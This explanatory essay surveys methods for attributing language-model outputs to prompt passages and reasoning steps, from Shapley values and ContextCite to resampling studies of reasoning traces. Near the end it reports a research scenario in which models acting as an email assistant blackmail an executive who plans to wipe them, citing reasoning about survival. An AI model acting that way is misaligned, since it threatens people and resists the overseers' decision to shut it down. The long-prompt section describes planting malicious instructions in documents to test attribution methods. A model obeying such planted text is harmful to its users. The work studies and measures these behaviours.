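Many methods use the logarithm of $v(S)$ or its average per token. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran each model 500 times on a prompt with top-p sampling and took the most frequent response. It then made the model reuse exactly those tokens for every score.

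Sampling noise can't affect the scores because nothing new is sampled. But the scores apply to the probability of one exact string, and investigators usually care about a class of outcomes. The string and the class coincide in the two-note example because the answer is a single letter, but a paragraph of medical advice can recommend the same drug in many wordings. Deleting an instruction to write formally would make the original wording much less probable, so the instruction would get a high score even if the model would still recommend the same drug without it.

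Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, generate a new text from each changed prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. These similarity scores depend less on exact wording, but if the model samples its output, part of any difference comes from random sampling. In their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought that scores based on similarity better explained how the model had produced a summary, and 35% preferred scores based on probabilities. The survey measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what is accurate.

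### Leaving parts out

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the drop in probability when one part is missing and all the others stay in place. With $N$ for the full set of parts:

$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In the two-note example, each note scores $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$.

One can also do the reverse and compute $v(\{i\})$, the probability of the completion with only part $i$ in the prompt. Each note then scores 0.85. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method fails when an answer combines several passages. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

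The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. It averages a part's effect over every possible set $R$ of other parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts. Equivalently, one adds the parts to an empty prompt in random order and averages how much the probability rises when part $i$ goes in. Half the time the first note goes in before the second and adds 0.65. Otherwise it goes in after and adds 0.05. Its score is the average, 0.35, and the two notes' scores add up to 0.70, their combined effect.

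The 0.05 is how much less probable B would have been without this note, and the 0.35 is the note's share of the 0.70 that the notes added together. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting one note would fix the problem needs the 0.05. The 0.35 is more useful for finding suspicious passages, because both notes look harmless under leave-one-out.

The Shapley value does not show how the notes combine, as the next table illustrates. The first row is the two-note example, and the other rows change only the probability of B when one note is present.

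| How the notes combine | B with neither | B with one | B with both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| they duplicate each other | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| their effects add up | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| they work only together | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Two interchangeable notes always receive equal shares of the total, so the last column never changes. The leave-one-out scores add up to less than 0.70 when the notes duplicate each other and to more than 0.70 when each depends on the other for its effect. Removing a group of parts together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate scores therefore helps distinguish these cases.

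### ContextCite and random removals

An exact Shapley value requires the probability of the completion for every subset of the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed a cheaper method that later work has often used as a baseline:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability, and compute the probability of the original response.
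3. Convert this probability to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat $n$ times and fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

The fitted weights are the scores:

$$\hat{w}, \hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\text{logit}\,v(S_k) - b - w \cdot z_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

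$S_k$ is the set of sentences kept in the $k$-th trial, and $z_k$ has a one for each kept sentence and a zero for each removed one. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and removing both changed the logit by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

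Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to find the text that led a model to make a statement, whether or not that text supports the statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though nothing in the context supports the resulting false statement. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, their method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

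The linear model works less well when parts duplicate each other. If we fit one to all four versions of the two-note prompt, without the penalty, each note gets a weight of 1.79 on the logit scale. The fitted model predicts a probability of B of 0.33 with neither note, 0.74 with one and 0.95 with both, but the true values are 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90. It implies that removing one note from the full prompt would lower the probability by about 0.20, which is four times the real effect. The weight describes a note's average effect across random deletions, so it is a poor guide to the effect of deleting that note from the full prompt.

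*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the same fitting procedure for individual tokens. This gives finer detail, but a long prompt has far more tokens than sentences.

### Working from paragraphs down to words

MExGen, a system by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores large units such as paragraphs or sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. This gives word-level detail for the passages that most affected the output, without further model calls for passages that had little effect.

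At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out, a restricted form of the Shapley value, or a linear fit called C-LIME. C-LIME differs from ContextCite in removing only a few units at a time, so the changed prompts stay close to the original. The number of trials is typically five or ten times the number of units. With $z_k$ as before and $s_k$ for the score of the output in trial $k$, it minimizes

$$\sum_{k} \pi(z_k)\,(w \cdot z_k - s_k)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

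where $\pi$ sets how much each trial counts and $R$ penalizes complicated solutions.

The researchers tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. On news summaries by Llama-3-8B, C-LIME scored 22.4, leave-one-out 22.1 and an existing Shapley-based tool 20.2. C-LIME is more elaborate than leave-one-out but scored only slightly higher, perhaps because a single news article contains less repetition than a collection of documents.

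They also asked models to rank the parts of the input themselves. The small Granite-3.3 scored 9.5 on one set of news articles, against 18.9 for C-LIME. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer to C-LIME on another set, scoring 13.5 against 14.1.

### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods measure how much the probability of the completion would change if the vectors representing the prompt's tokens changed very slightly. In the version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, the score of a part is

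$$s_i = \sum_{t \in i} \big\lVert \nabla_{e_t} \log v(N) \big\rVert_1$$

where $e_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and the bars mean adding up the absolute values of its entries. All the text stays in place, and one backward pass through the network yields every score. But the absolute values discard the direction of the effect, so a note that favoured B and a note that opposed it can score the same. The gradient also describes only tiny changes. If the notes have already made B nearly certain, a tiny change to either may have almost no effect, much like removing one of two duplicates.

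Attention scores don't involve any change to the prompt. They use the weights with which the network mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. A simple version averages the weight on each token over all $L$ layers and all $H$ attention heads (the parallel attention operations in a layer), then adds up the tokens in a part:

$$s_i = \sum_{t \in i} \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l,\,h} a_t^{(l,h)}$$

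Using attention weights to assign credit takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. However, a large weight shows only that an attention head drew information from a token, and later layers may ignore that information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly describes raw attention as efficient but not always faithful to the model's decisions.

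*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. The full method took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens. Splitting each text into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.54. Some current models accept prompts about 500 times as long as these examples.

### Long prompts

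Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods on documents averaging between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. They inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They then split the document into 100-word passages and used each method to find the five most responsible for the wrong answer. A document of 18,400 words has 184 passages, which form about $10^{55}$ subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values.

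The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia documents, which averaged about 11,200 words, and on stories, which averaged about 18,400. Precision is the share of named passages that contained part of a planted instruction.

| Method | Precision, Wikipedia | Seconds | Precision, stories | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient | 0.06 | 9 | 0.05 | 11 |
| asking the model to cite passages | 0.22 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 |
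| leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.21 | 464 |
| Shapley, from 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 trials | 0.72 | 411 | 0.78 | 648 |
| each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.96 | 645 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in the prompt. Testing each passage alone was fast, and it worked well because each copy was enough to cause the wrong answer. But when Wang and colleagues planted two texts that misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, testing each passage alone found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

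To find $K$ passages, TracLLM divides the document into $2K$ groups and scores each group as a unit. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. Finding five passages among 10,240 would take 11 rounds of ten groups each, compared with 10,240 removals for leave-one-out.

TracLLM also changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest 20% of the increases. In the two-note example, this would give each note 0.65, its effect when the other note is absent. This helps find passages that may be responsible, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Wang and colleagues prove that their search, with exact Shapley values and a large enough $K$, finds all the responsible passages both when the output requires all of them and when it requires at least one. The two-note example fits neither case, because the model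 sometimes answers B without any notes.

Documents that nobody has tampered with can also contain the same fact in several places. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. An independent check suggested the true figure was 30 to 33%, because the original annotation had missed some copies. Repetition was most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions relied on a fact that had copies elsewhere.

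They then gave four models six-page extracts and covered either the marked source or every known copy of the fact. When a copy was present, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of its originally correct answers with the marked source covered, and 53% with every known copy covered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 86% and 31%. Depending on the model, 41 to 56% of the correct answers remained correct when only the marked source was covered but not when every known copy was. Someone who covered only the marked source would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on it. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but the effect was large in all four.

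ContextCite, run on the same extracts with 128 trials, divided credit among copies. The marked source got about a third of the score it got without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together got about as much as a single source normally would.

Random deletion may miss a hint's effect when the prompt repeats the hint many times. If a hint appears in ten sentences, and each trial keeps each sentence with probability one half, only about one trial in 1,000 deletes all ten. A set of 32 trials would probably include no prompt without the hint, so all ten sentences would score near zero. Sampling random orders for the Shapley value avoids this because every order starts from an empty prompt, and the effect appears when the first copy is added.

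Another remedy is to find the copies first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) compare passages with the marked source. Covering everything it identified as a copy reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. This was 78% of the reduction they got by covering all the copies in their annotation.

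### Knowledge that deletion can't remove

A model may also have learned a passage's content during training, in which case the information remains in the weights after the passage is deleted. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they wrote a context that combined three passages from those documents with three that the models had not seen in this training. They applied four attribution methods to each model before and after the training.

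Passage rankings differed considerably between the two versions of a model. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew, but their best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is only weak evidence against the methods, because they produce a single number per passage and the researchers had to devise their own rules for turning those numbers into labels.

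Trinh and colleagues consider the changes in ranking a fault, because a passage that contributes to an answer still does so after the model has learned the same facts. Whether they are a fault depends on what the score is for. If the model would now give the same answer without the passage, a leave-one-out score near zero is correct. But that score doesn't show that the model ignored the passage, since the model may have used it despite already knowing the same facts.

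### Unnatural prompts

Deleting text can produce prompts that nobody would write. If the sentence that names a treatment is deleted, the "It" in a later sentence such as "It is the safer option" no longer refers to anything. The output's probability may then drop because of the broken reference rather than the missing information. Randomly deleting half the sentences makes this problem common, which is one reason to prefer methods like C-LIME that delete little at a time.

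One can also replace the text with a placeholder, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention, or have another model write a plausible substitute, which takes more compute. Each method compares the passage with a different alternative, so the scores can differ without any being wrong. A control helps show how much the disruption matters. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines with the same total area as the relevant ones, only 4 to 10% of the correct answers changed.

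Another approach is to vary the question and keep the context fixed. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction, and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The paper's scores follow influence through the network's internal features. For every question, the relevant paragraph received a larger share than it had with a neutral question. The test didn't include duplicate instructions.

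### Do the scores identify actual causes?

An attribution score measures the size of an effect, which yes-or-no definitions of an actual cause leave out. The Shapley value also finds duplicates that leave-one-out misses, by averaging over prompts that never existed, including one with neither note. Fenton-Glynn's definition likewise lets us suppose that the other note was absent, but unlike the Shapley value, it then checks what actually happened between the cause and the effect.

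*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects all women without checking their credit, but checks men's credit and rejects those with bad credit. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Her sex caused the rejection, not her credit, which the bank never checked.

Suppose that half the applicants are women and that half of each sex have bad credit. An applicant about whom we know nothing has a 0.75 chance of rejection. The chance rises to 1 if we learn either that the applicant is a woman or that the applicant has bad credit. The Shapley value therefore gives Alice's sex and her credit 0.125 each. This case has the same pattern of inputs and outputs as the forest fire with the match and the lightning, but it differs in an intermediate step, the credit check, which never took place.

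The same problem arises when two passages state the same fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that masking one, the other or both can't show which one the model used.

Investigators can often read the chain of thought, which is an intermediate step between the prompt and the answer. Suppose again that the notes affect the answer only by getting the model to cite them in its reasoning. In a run where the reasoning doesn't cite them and the model answers B anyway, the notes didn't cause the answer. Yet their Shapley values, computed from the overall probability of B, are still 0.35 each. If the investigator holds the reasoning fixed and scores only the final answer, both notes correctly get zero.

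But holding the reasoning fixed gives the wrong result in an ordinary run, where the reasoning does cite the notes. Given that reasoning, the model is almost certain to answer B even without the notes in the prompt. The notes again get zero credit, although this time they caused the answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this second error. It criticizes methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each token, leaving out influence that passes through earlier tokens. Its method draws a graph of how strongly each prompt token and each generated token influenced later ones, then combines the influences along every path. In the ordinary run, the notes would get credit for the reasoning and, through it, for the answer. The result still depends on the scores for the individual links, so duplicates can remain hidden.

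A list of scores also leaves the investigator to decide which parts of the prompt count as causes. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) cites the computer scientist Tim Miller's argument that weighted contributions are not yet an explanation, because an explanation must select some causes and contrast the outcome with an alternative. Attribution scores for the probability of answer B compare B with everything else the model might have written. To explain why the model answered B rather than A, one could score each part's effect on the difference between the two answers' logits.

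### Computing actual causes

Urbaniak and colleagues try to combine the two traditions in a method called Probabilistic Causal Impact. The Halpern-Pearl definitions ask whether there is any set of other variables that, when held fixed, makes the outcome depend on the candidate cause. Their method samples many such sets and averages the results:

1. Choose some candidate causes at random, and some other variables to hold at their actual values.
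2. Draw alternative values for the candidates.
3. Simulate whether the outcome still happens when the candidates keep their actual values, and whether it changes when they take the alternative values.
4. Average the results over many samples.

In Alice's case, some samples hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check. With that fixed, the bank would have given her the loan if she had been a man. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes the decision depend on her credit, so the method ranks her sex higher. Urbaniak and colleagues report that their method would rank her credit above her sex if it held no variables fixed.

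On synthetic models, the method matched the standard verdicts about actual causes in all ten comparisons. An exact search exceeded the 60-minute limit at 17 variables. The sampling method reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and still identified causes correctly 85% of the time with as many as 89 variables.

Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed. The analyst must also assign a probability to each combination and each alternative value, and these choices affect the scores. The biggest obstacle for language models is that the method needs a causal model that includes the intermediate steps. The analyst could build one for the two-note example, with variables for the notes, whether the reasoning cites them, and the answer, but for a real prompt and network, choosing such variables is a large part of the problem.

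*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) finds exact causes under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition. The networks take yes-or-no inputs that can influence one another, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses and whether they are short of cash. Each variable in a possible explanation can be part of the cause, be held at its actual value, or follow from the others, so 28 variables allow $3^{28}$ combinations, or about 23 trillion.

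Their algorithm tests the combinations in groups. For each candidate cause, it leaves the roles of the other variables open and calculates the lowest and highest output the network could give. If no output in that range would change the prediction, the algorithm discards the whole group. If every output in the range would change it, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it fixes the role of one more variable, which splits the group in two, and repeats the calculation for each half.

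The algorithm found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables within 180 seconds per case. In total, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause, so a tool that reports a single cause will often omit other equally valid ones. In a case study of a US food assistance program, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

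These results assume that someone has supplied a correct causal model of the inputs. They also concern problems far smaller than a long prompt. In Wang and colleagues' test, for example, the 184 passages of a story would allow about $10^{88}$ combinations of roles.

Reyd and colleagues give up the guarantee of finding every cause to handle larger models, including ones that involve chance. Their search starts with small sets of variables, keeps the most promising ones and extends those. This requires a test of whether a change prevents the outcome and a measure of how close it comes to doing so. For a language model, the probability of B is an obvious measure, and an investigator might count B as prevented when it falls below one half. In the two-note example, the search would find that removing one note isn't enough, add the other, and report the pair. It could easily fail if the prompt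 contained thirty copies of the same hint, because removing the first few would hardly change the probability, leaving little basis for choosing which sets to extend.

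## Resampling from points inside the completion

Scores for parts of the prompt leave out much of what happens between the prompt and the answer. To test the steps of a model's reasoning, an investigator cuts the completion at some token or sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often each outcome follows. Each continuation uses new sampling noise, so the results are fresh-draw counterfactuals.

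### The probability of the answer during generation

Let $E$ be the outcome class, $x$ the prompt, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the steps of the completion, which can be tokens or sentences. The probability of the outcome after $t$ steps is

$$p(t) = P(E \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Before generation starts, this is $p(0)$. At the end it is 1 if the completion belongs to $E$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Before each draw, the expected change in $p(t)$ is zero, because $p(t)$ is already an average over all the possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities:

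$$p(t) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_t)\; P(E \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_t, w)$$

So a step can raise the probability of $E$ only if some other possible step would have lowered it. In a run that did end in $E$, the actual changes add up to the distance from the starting probability to 1:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[p(t) - p(t-1)\big] = 1 - p(0)$$

Suppose a user asks a model to recommend one of two laptops, A or B, and the model writes three sentences.

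| Latest sentence | Probability of B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (prompt only) | 0.40 | |
| "Both would suit a student." | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| "Battery life matters most here." | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| "I recommend B." | 1.00 | +0.15 |

The changes add up to 0.60, and two thirds of that came with the sentence about battery life. The probability was already 0.40 before the model drew any token, and that part depends on the prompt and the weights. In the two-note example the starting probability is 0.90, so the draws add only 0.10.

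The change at a step is smaller than the difference the step makes compared with its alternatives. If the battery sentence had a probability of 0.30, the other possible second sentences must lead to B with an average probability of about 0.28, because $0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.28$ is about 0.45. Having this sentence and not another therefore made a difference of 0.57, although $p(t)$ rose by only 0.40. In general, for a step with probability $q$,

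$$\text{change in } p = (1 - q) \times (\text{probability of } E \text{ with the step} - \text{average probability with the alternatives})$$

A step that the model takes 99% of the time can't change $p(t)$ by more than 0.01, however much the answer depends on it.

Investigators usually choose a run because of how it ended, which affects how they should expect $p(t)$ to behave. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that among runs that reach the correct answer, the average of $p(t)$ never falls from one step to the next. Suppose the next step moves $p$ from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. Over all runs, the average stays at 0.5. But 80% of the runs that end in $E$ went through 0.8, so the average for those runs is 0.68. A rising curve in a run chosen for its ending is therefore not evidence that reasoning improves the model's chances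 in general.

The probability of reaching a correct answer can still fall a long way during a single run that eventually succeeds. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Bachmann and colleagues classed only 15 to 45% of the probability curves for correct answers as monotonic, depending on the model. In up to 20% of cases, the probability stayed low until a late jump. They attribute these jumps almost entirely to guessing, where the answer had little to do with the reasoning before it.

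The continuations must also have enough tokens to finish. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut reasoning traces from two small models on 89 mathematics problems and first allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The success rate sometimes jumped partway through a trace, as if the model had made a breakthrough. But with a limit of 4,096 tokens, one model solved the same problems after only the first 16 tokens of its trace. The jumps had marked the point where the remaining reasoning fit within the limit. Bulut then compared continuing a trace with starting over on the same total token budget. Only one of the 178 model-problem pairs met the criteria for a breakthrough that came from the text itself.

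### Eells on probabilities through time

The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed in 1991 that we judge causation on a single occasion by following the probability of the effect through time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes the four relations that Eells distinguished between an earlier event and a later effect:

- The effect happened *because of* the event if its probability was higher just after the event than just before, and stayed higher until the effect occurred.
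- It happened *despite* the event if its probability was lower just after, and rose only gradually from then on.
- It happened *independently of* the event if its probability was the same just before and just after, and rose only gradually from then on.
- It happened *autonomously of* the event if its probability rose at first but fell back to its earlier level, or below, before the effect occurred.

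In the laptop example, the model recommended B because of the battery sentence. The last relation covers influences that disappear before the final answer. In the run where the prompt contained the two notes but the reasoning didn't cite them, the model still answered B. The notes had raised the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.90, but it fell back to 0.20 once the reasoning ended without citing them. The model therefore answered B autonomously of the notes, and Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the same result.

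For most events, nobody knows the probabilities well enough to apply this theory with confidence. The encyclopedia describes a golfer whose sliced ball hits a tree and lands in the hole. On Eells's analysis, the ball went in because of the slice. The chance of it going in was low when the club hit the ball, but rose above its original level once the ball was heading for that tree. The encyclopedia questions whether these are the most natural probabilities to assign. With a language model, an investigator can measure the probabilities. *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind* points out that Eells's theory also requires the probability to jump at a point in time. This requirement may be a problem for golf balls, but not for text, which always changes by whole tokens.

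Preemption is harder to handle. Suppose a model has a reliable method that leads to B 90% of the time and a riskier one that leads to B 50% of the time, and it picks the reliable one in nine runs out of ten. The probability of B is initially 0.86. In this run, the model picks the riskier method, so the probability drops to 0.50, but the method works and the model answers B. By Eells's definitions, the model answered B despite picking the riskier method, even though it reached B through that method. Suzy's throw, which replaced Billy's better one, has the same structure. Eells (2002) returned to preemption in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events*, with an approach that relies on a particular conception of events.

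### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, were among the first to follow these probabilities token by token. They used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

1. Generate one answer.
2. At each position, list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each of these tokens, generate 30 continuations and record the final answers.
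4. Average the results, weighting each token and continuation by its probability.

A statistical test for sudden changes then found at least one in 63% of the answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, in 43% on a broad set of exam questions, and in none on a simple task about coin flips.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia". From then on it was nearly certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. This fork is easy to understand, since the token begins a false statement that the rest of the answer relies on. Other forks are harder to understand. In a problem about electricity use, the final number depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by" at one point. Resampling shows that the probabilities changed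 there, but the choice of a parenthesis does little to explain the number.

The method used about a million tokens per answer, and estimates from 30 continuations are noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so two neighbouring estimates will often differ by 10 points or more even when the true probability has not changed.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found that most of the jitter in such curves is noise of this kind. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. With hundreds of continuations for each alternative token, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The noise shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if chance alone produced it. This suggests that the 2024 picture of highly erratic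 text generation was exaggerated.

The smoothness also reduces the computation the method needs. Bigelow and colleagues wrote a program that looks for sudden changes and pools the data from neighbouring positions between those changes. Combined with testing only some positions, this cut the total computation to about an eighth with a small increase in error. But skipping positions can hide a fork, and at the largest forks the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. An investigator could use the reduced version to find the likely forks in a run and then use most of the available computation on those.

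Noise matters most when attributing a failure to a single token. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations after every token of seven models' mathematical answers. They called a token a cliff if the success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise. In one example, a model factorizing 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations after that were wrong.

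They then took wrong answers that contained a cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Because these continuations were new, the noise that helped select the token can't explain the gap.

Some of the cliffs can't be real, though. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues classed 48% of the cliffs as deterministic, meaning that the model had given the token a probability above 0.99. By the formula above, such a token can't lower the true success rate by as much as 0.01, but a drop had to be at least 0.18 to count as a cliff. These cliffs are probably due to chance. When the true success rate stays at 0.5, two sets of 64 continuations will differ by enough to count as a cliff about once in 300 comparisons, and an answer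 can have many hundreds of tokens.

Testing only some tokens saves money, but the model's uncertainty about the next token is an unreliable way to choose them, because it may concern only the wording. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a reasoning trace of 67,117 characters in which six of the ten points selected by token uncertainty fell in a stretch where the model was already certain to give the right answer.

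### Planning and computing

Sentences are often a more useful unit than tokens because they usually correspond to a step of reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence $S_i$, the researchers ran 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$. They kept only the reruns in which $T_i$ had a different meaning from $S_i$, and compared the final answers:

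$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with the sentence and $p(A')$ the distribution without it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and larger the more they differ. In the laptop example, the probability of B is 0.85 with the battery sentence and 0.28 with the alternatives, which gives an importance of 0.82. The measure doesn't show direction, so a sentence that made B less likely could get the same score.

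Filtering out similar sentences fixes the problem with steps the model nearly always takes, but only if the model sometimes does something else. If all 100 reruns produce the same thought, the filter removes them all and leaves nothing to compare.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, because most continuations did the conversion and got 19. Forcing an immediate answer did not show the rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

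The two methods also gave different results overall. With forced answers, sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effects. With resampling, the largest effects came from sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Once the model has planned a calculation, it will usually carry it out, so doing so barely changes the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on it. The plan therefore helps show when the answer became likely, but explaining how the model obtained the number 19 also requires the calculation.

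### Thoughts that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model makes the same point later. The later sentence is then a backup, like Billy's rock. Suppose that when the model replaces the battery sentence with something else, it still brings up battery life later in 80% of reruns. In those reruns the probability of B is 0.85, and in the others it is 0.25. The overall probability without the sentence is then

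$$0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.73$$

Removing the sentence lowers the probability of B by 0.12, but keeping the thought out altogether lowers it by 0.60. The two notes had the same pattern.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently a thought returns, which they call its resilience:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
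3. If it is similar enough, add one to the score and resample again from there.
4. Stop when the new text contains nothing similar enough, or at a preset limit.

They then recalculate importance using only the reruns in which the thought never returned.

They applied this to a scenario adapted from earlier Anthropic research, in which a model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. The model learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5pm and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences make self-preservation seem like the motive for the blackmail.

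Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them completely hardly changed the distribution of outcomes. Their importance scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if blackmail had a probability of 50%. Sentences about planning the blackmail had much higher importance scores.

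The contrast between these two kinds of sentence is less informative than it looks. Reruns in which a thought never returns may differ in other ways too, so selecting them is not the same as preventing the thought from returning. Planning sentences also get high scores almost by definition, because a run in which the model never writes anything like "send Kyle an email threatening to expose the affair" can hardly end in blackmail.

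The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, and the researchers got a similar result when they inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning. The score is good evidence that writing these sentences did little to cause the blackmail. The threat of being wiped may still have played a role, because it was in the prompt throughout and the network could have responded to it without putting it into words. Macar and colleagues say their result isn't definitive because they looked only at the text. Other researchers have tested the threat itself by editing the prompt.

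All these results depend on a rule for when two sentences have the same meaning. Both papers convert sentences into vectors and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the dataset, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. The median is a convenient cutoff, but sentences below it don't necessarily express different thoughts. If the cutoff is too high, a paraphrase counts as a different thought, and a backup goes unnoticed. If it is too low, few reruns count as lacking the thought, because sentences like "Battery life matters most" and "Battery life hardly matters", which share most of their words, might count as the same. An investigator should check whether a result holds for several cutoffs, and read some of the reruns.

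### What to put in place of a sentence

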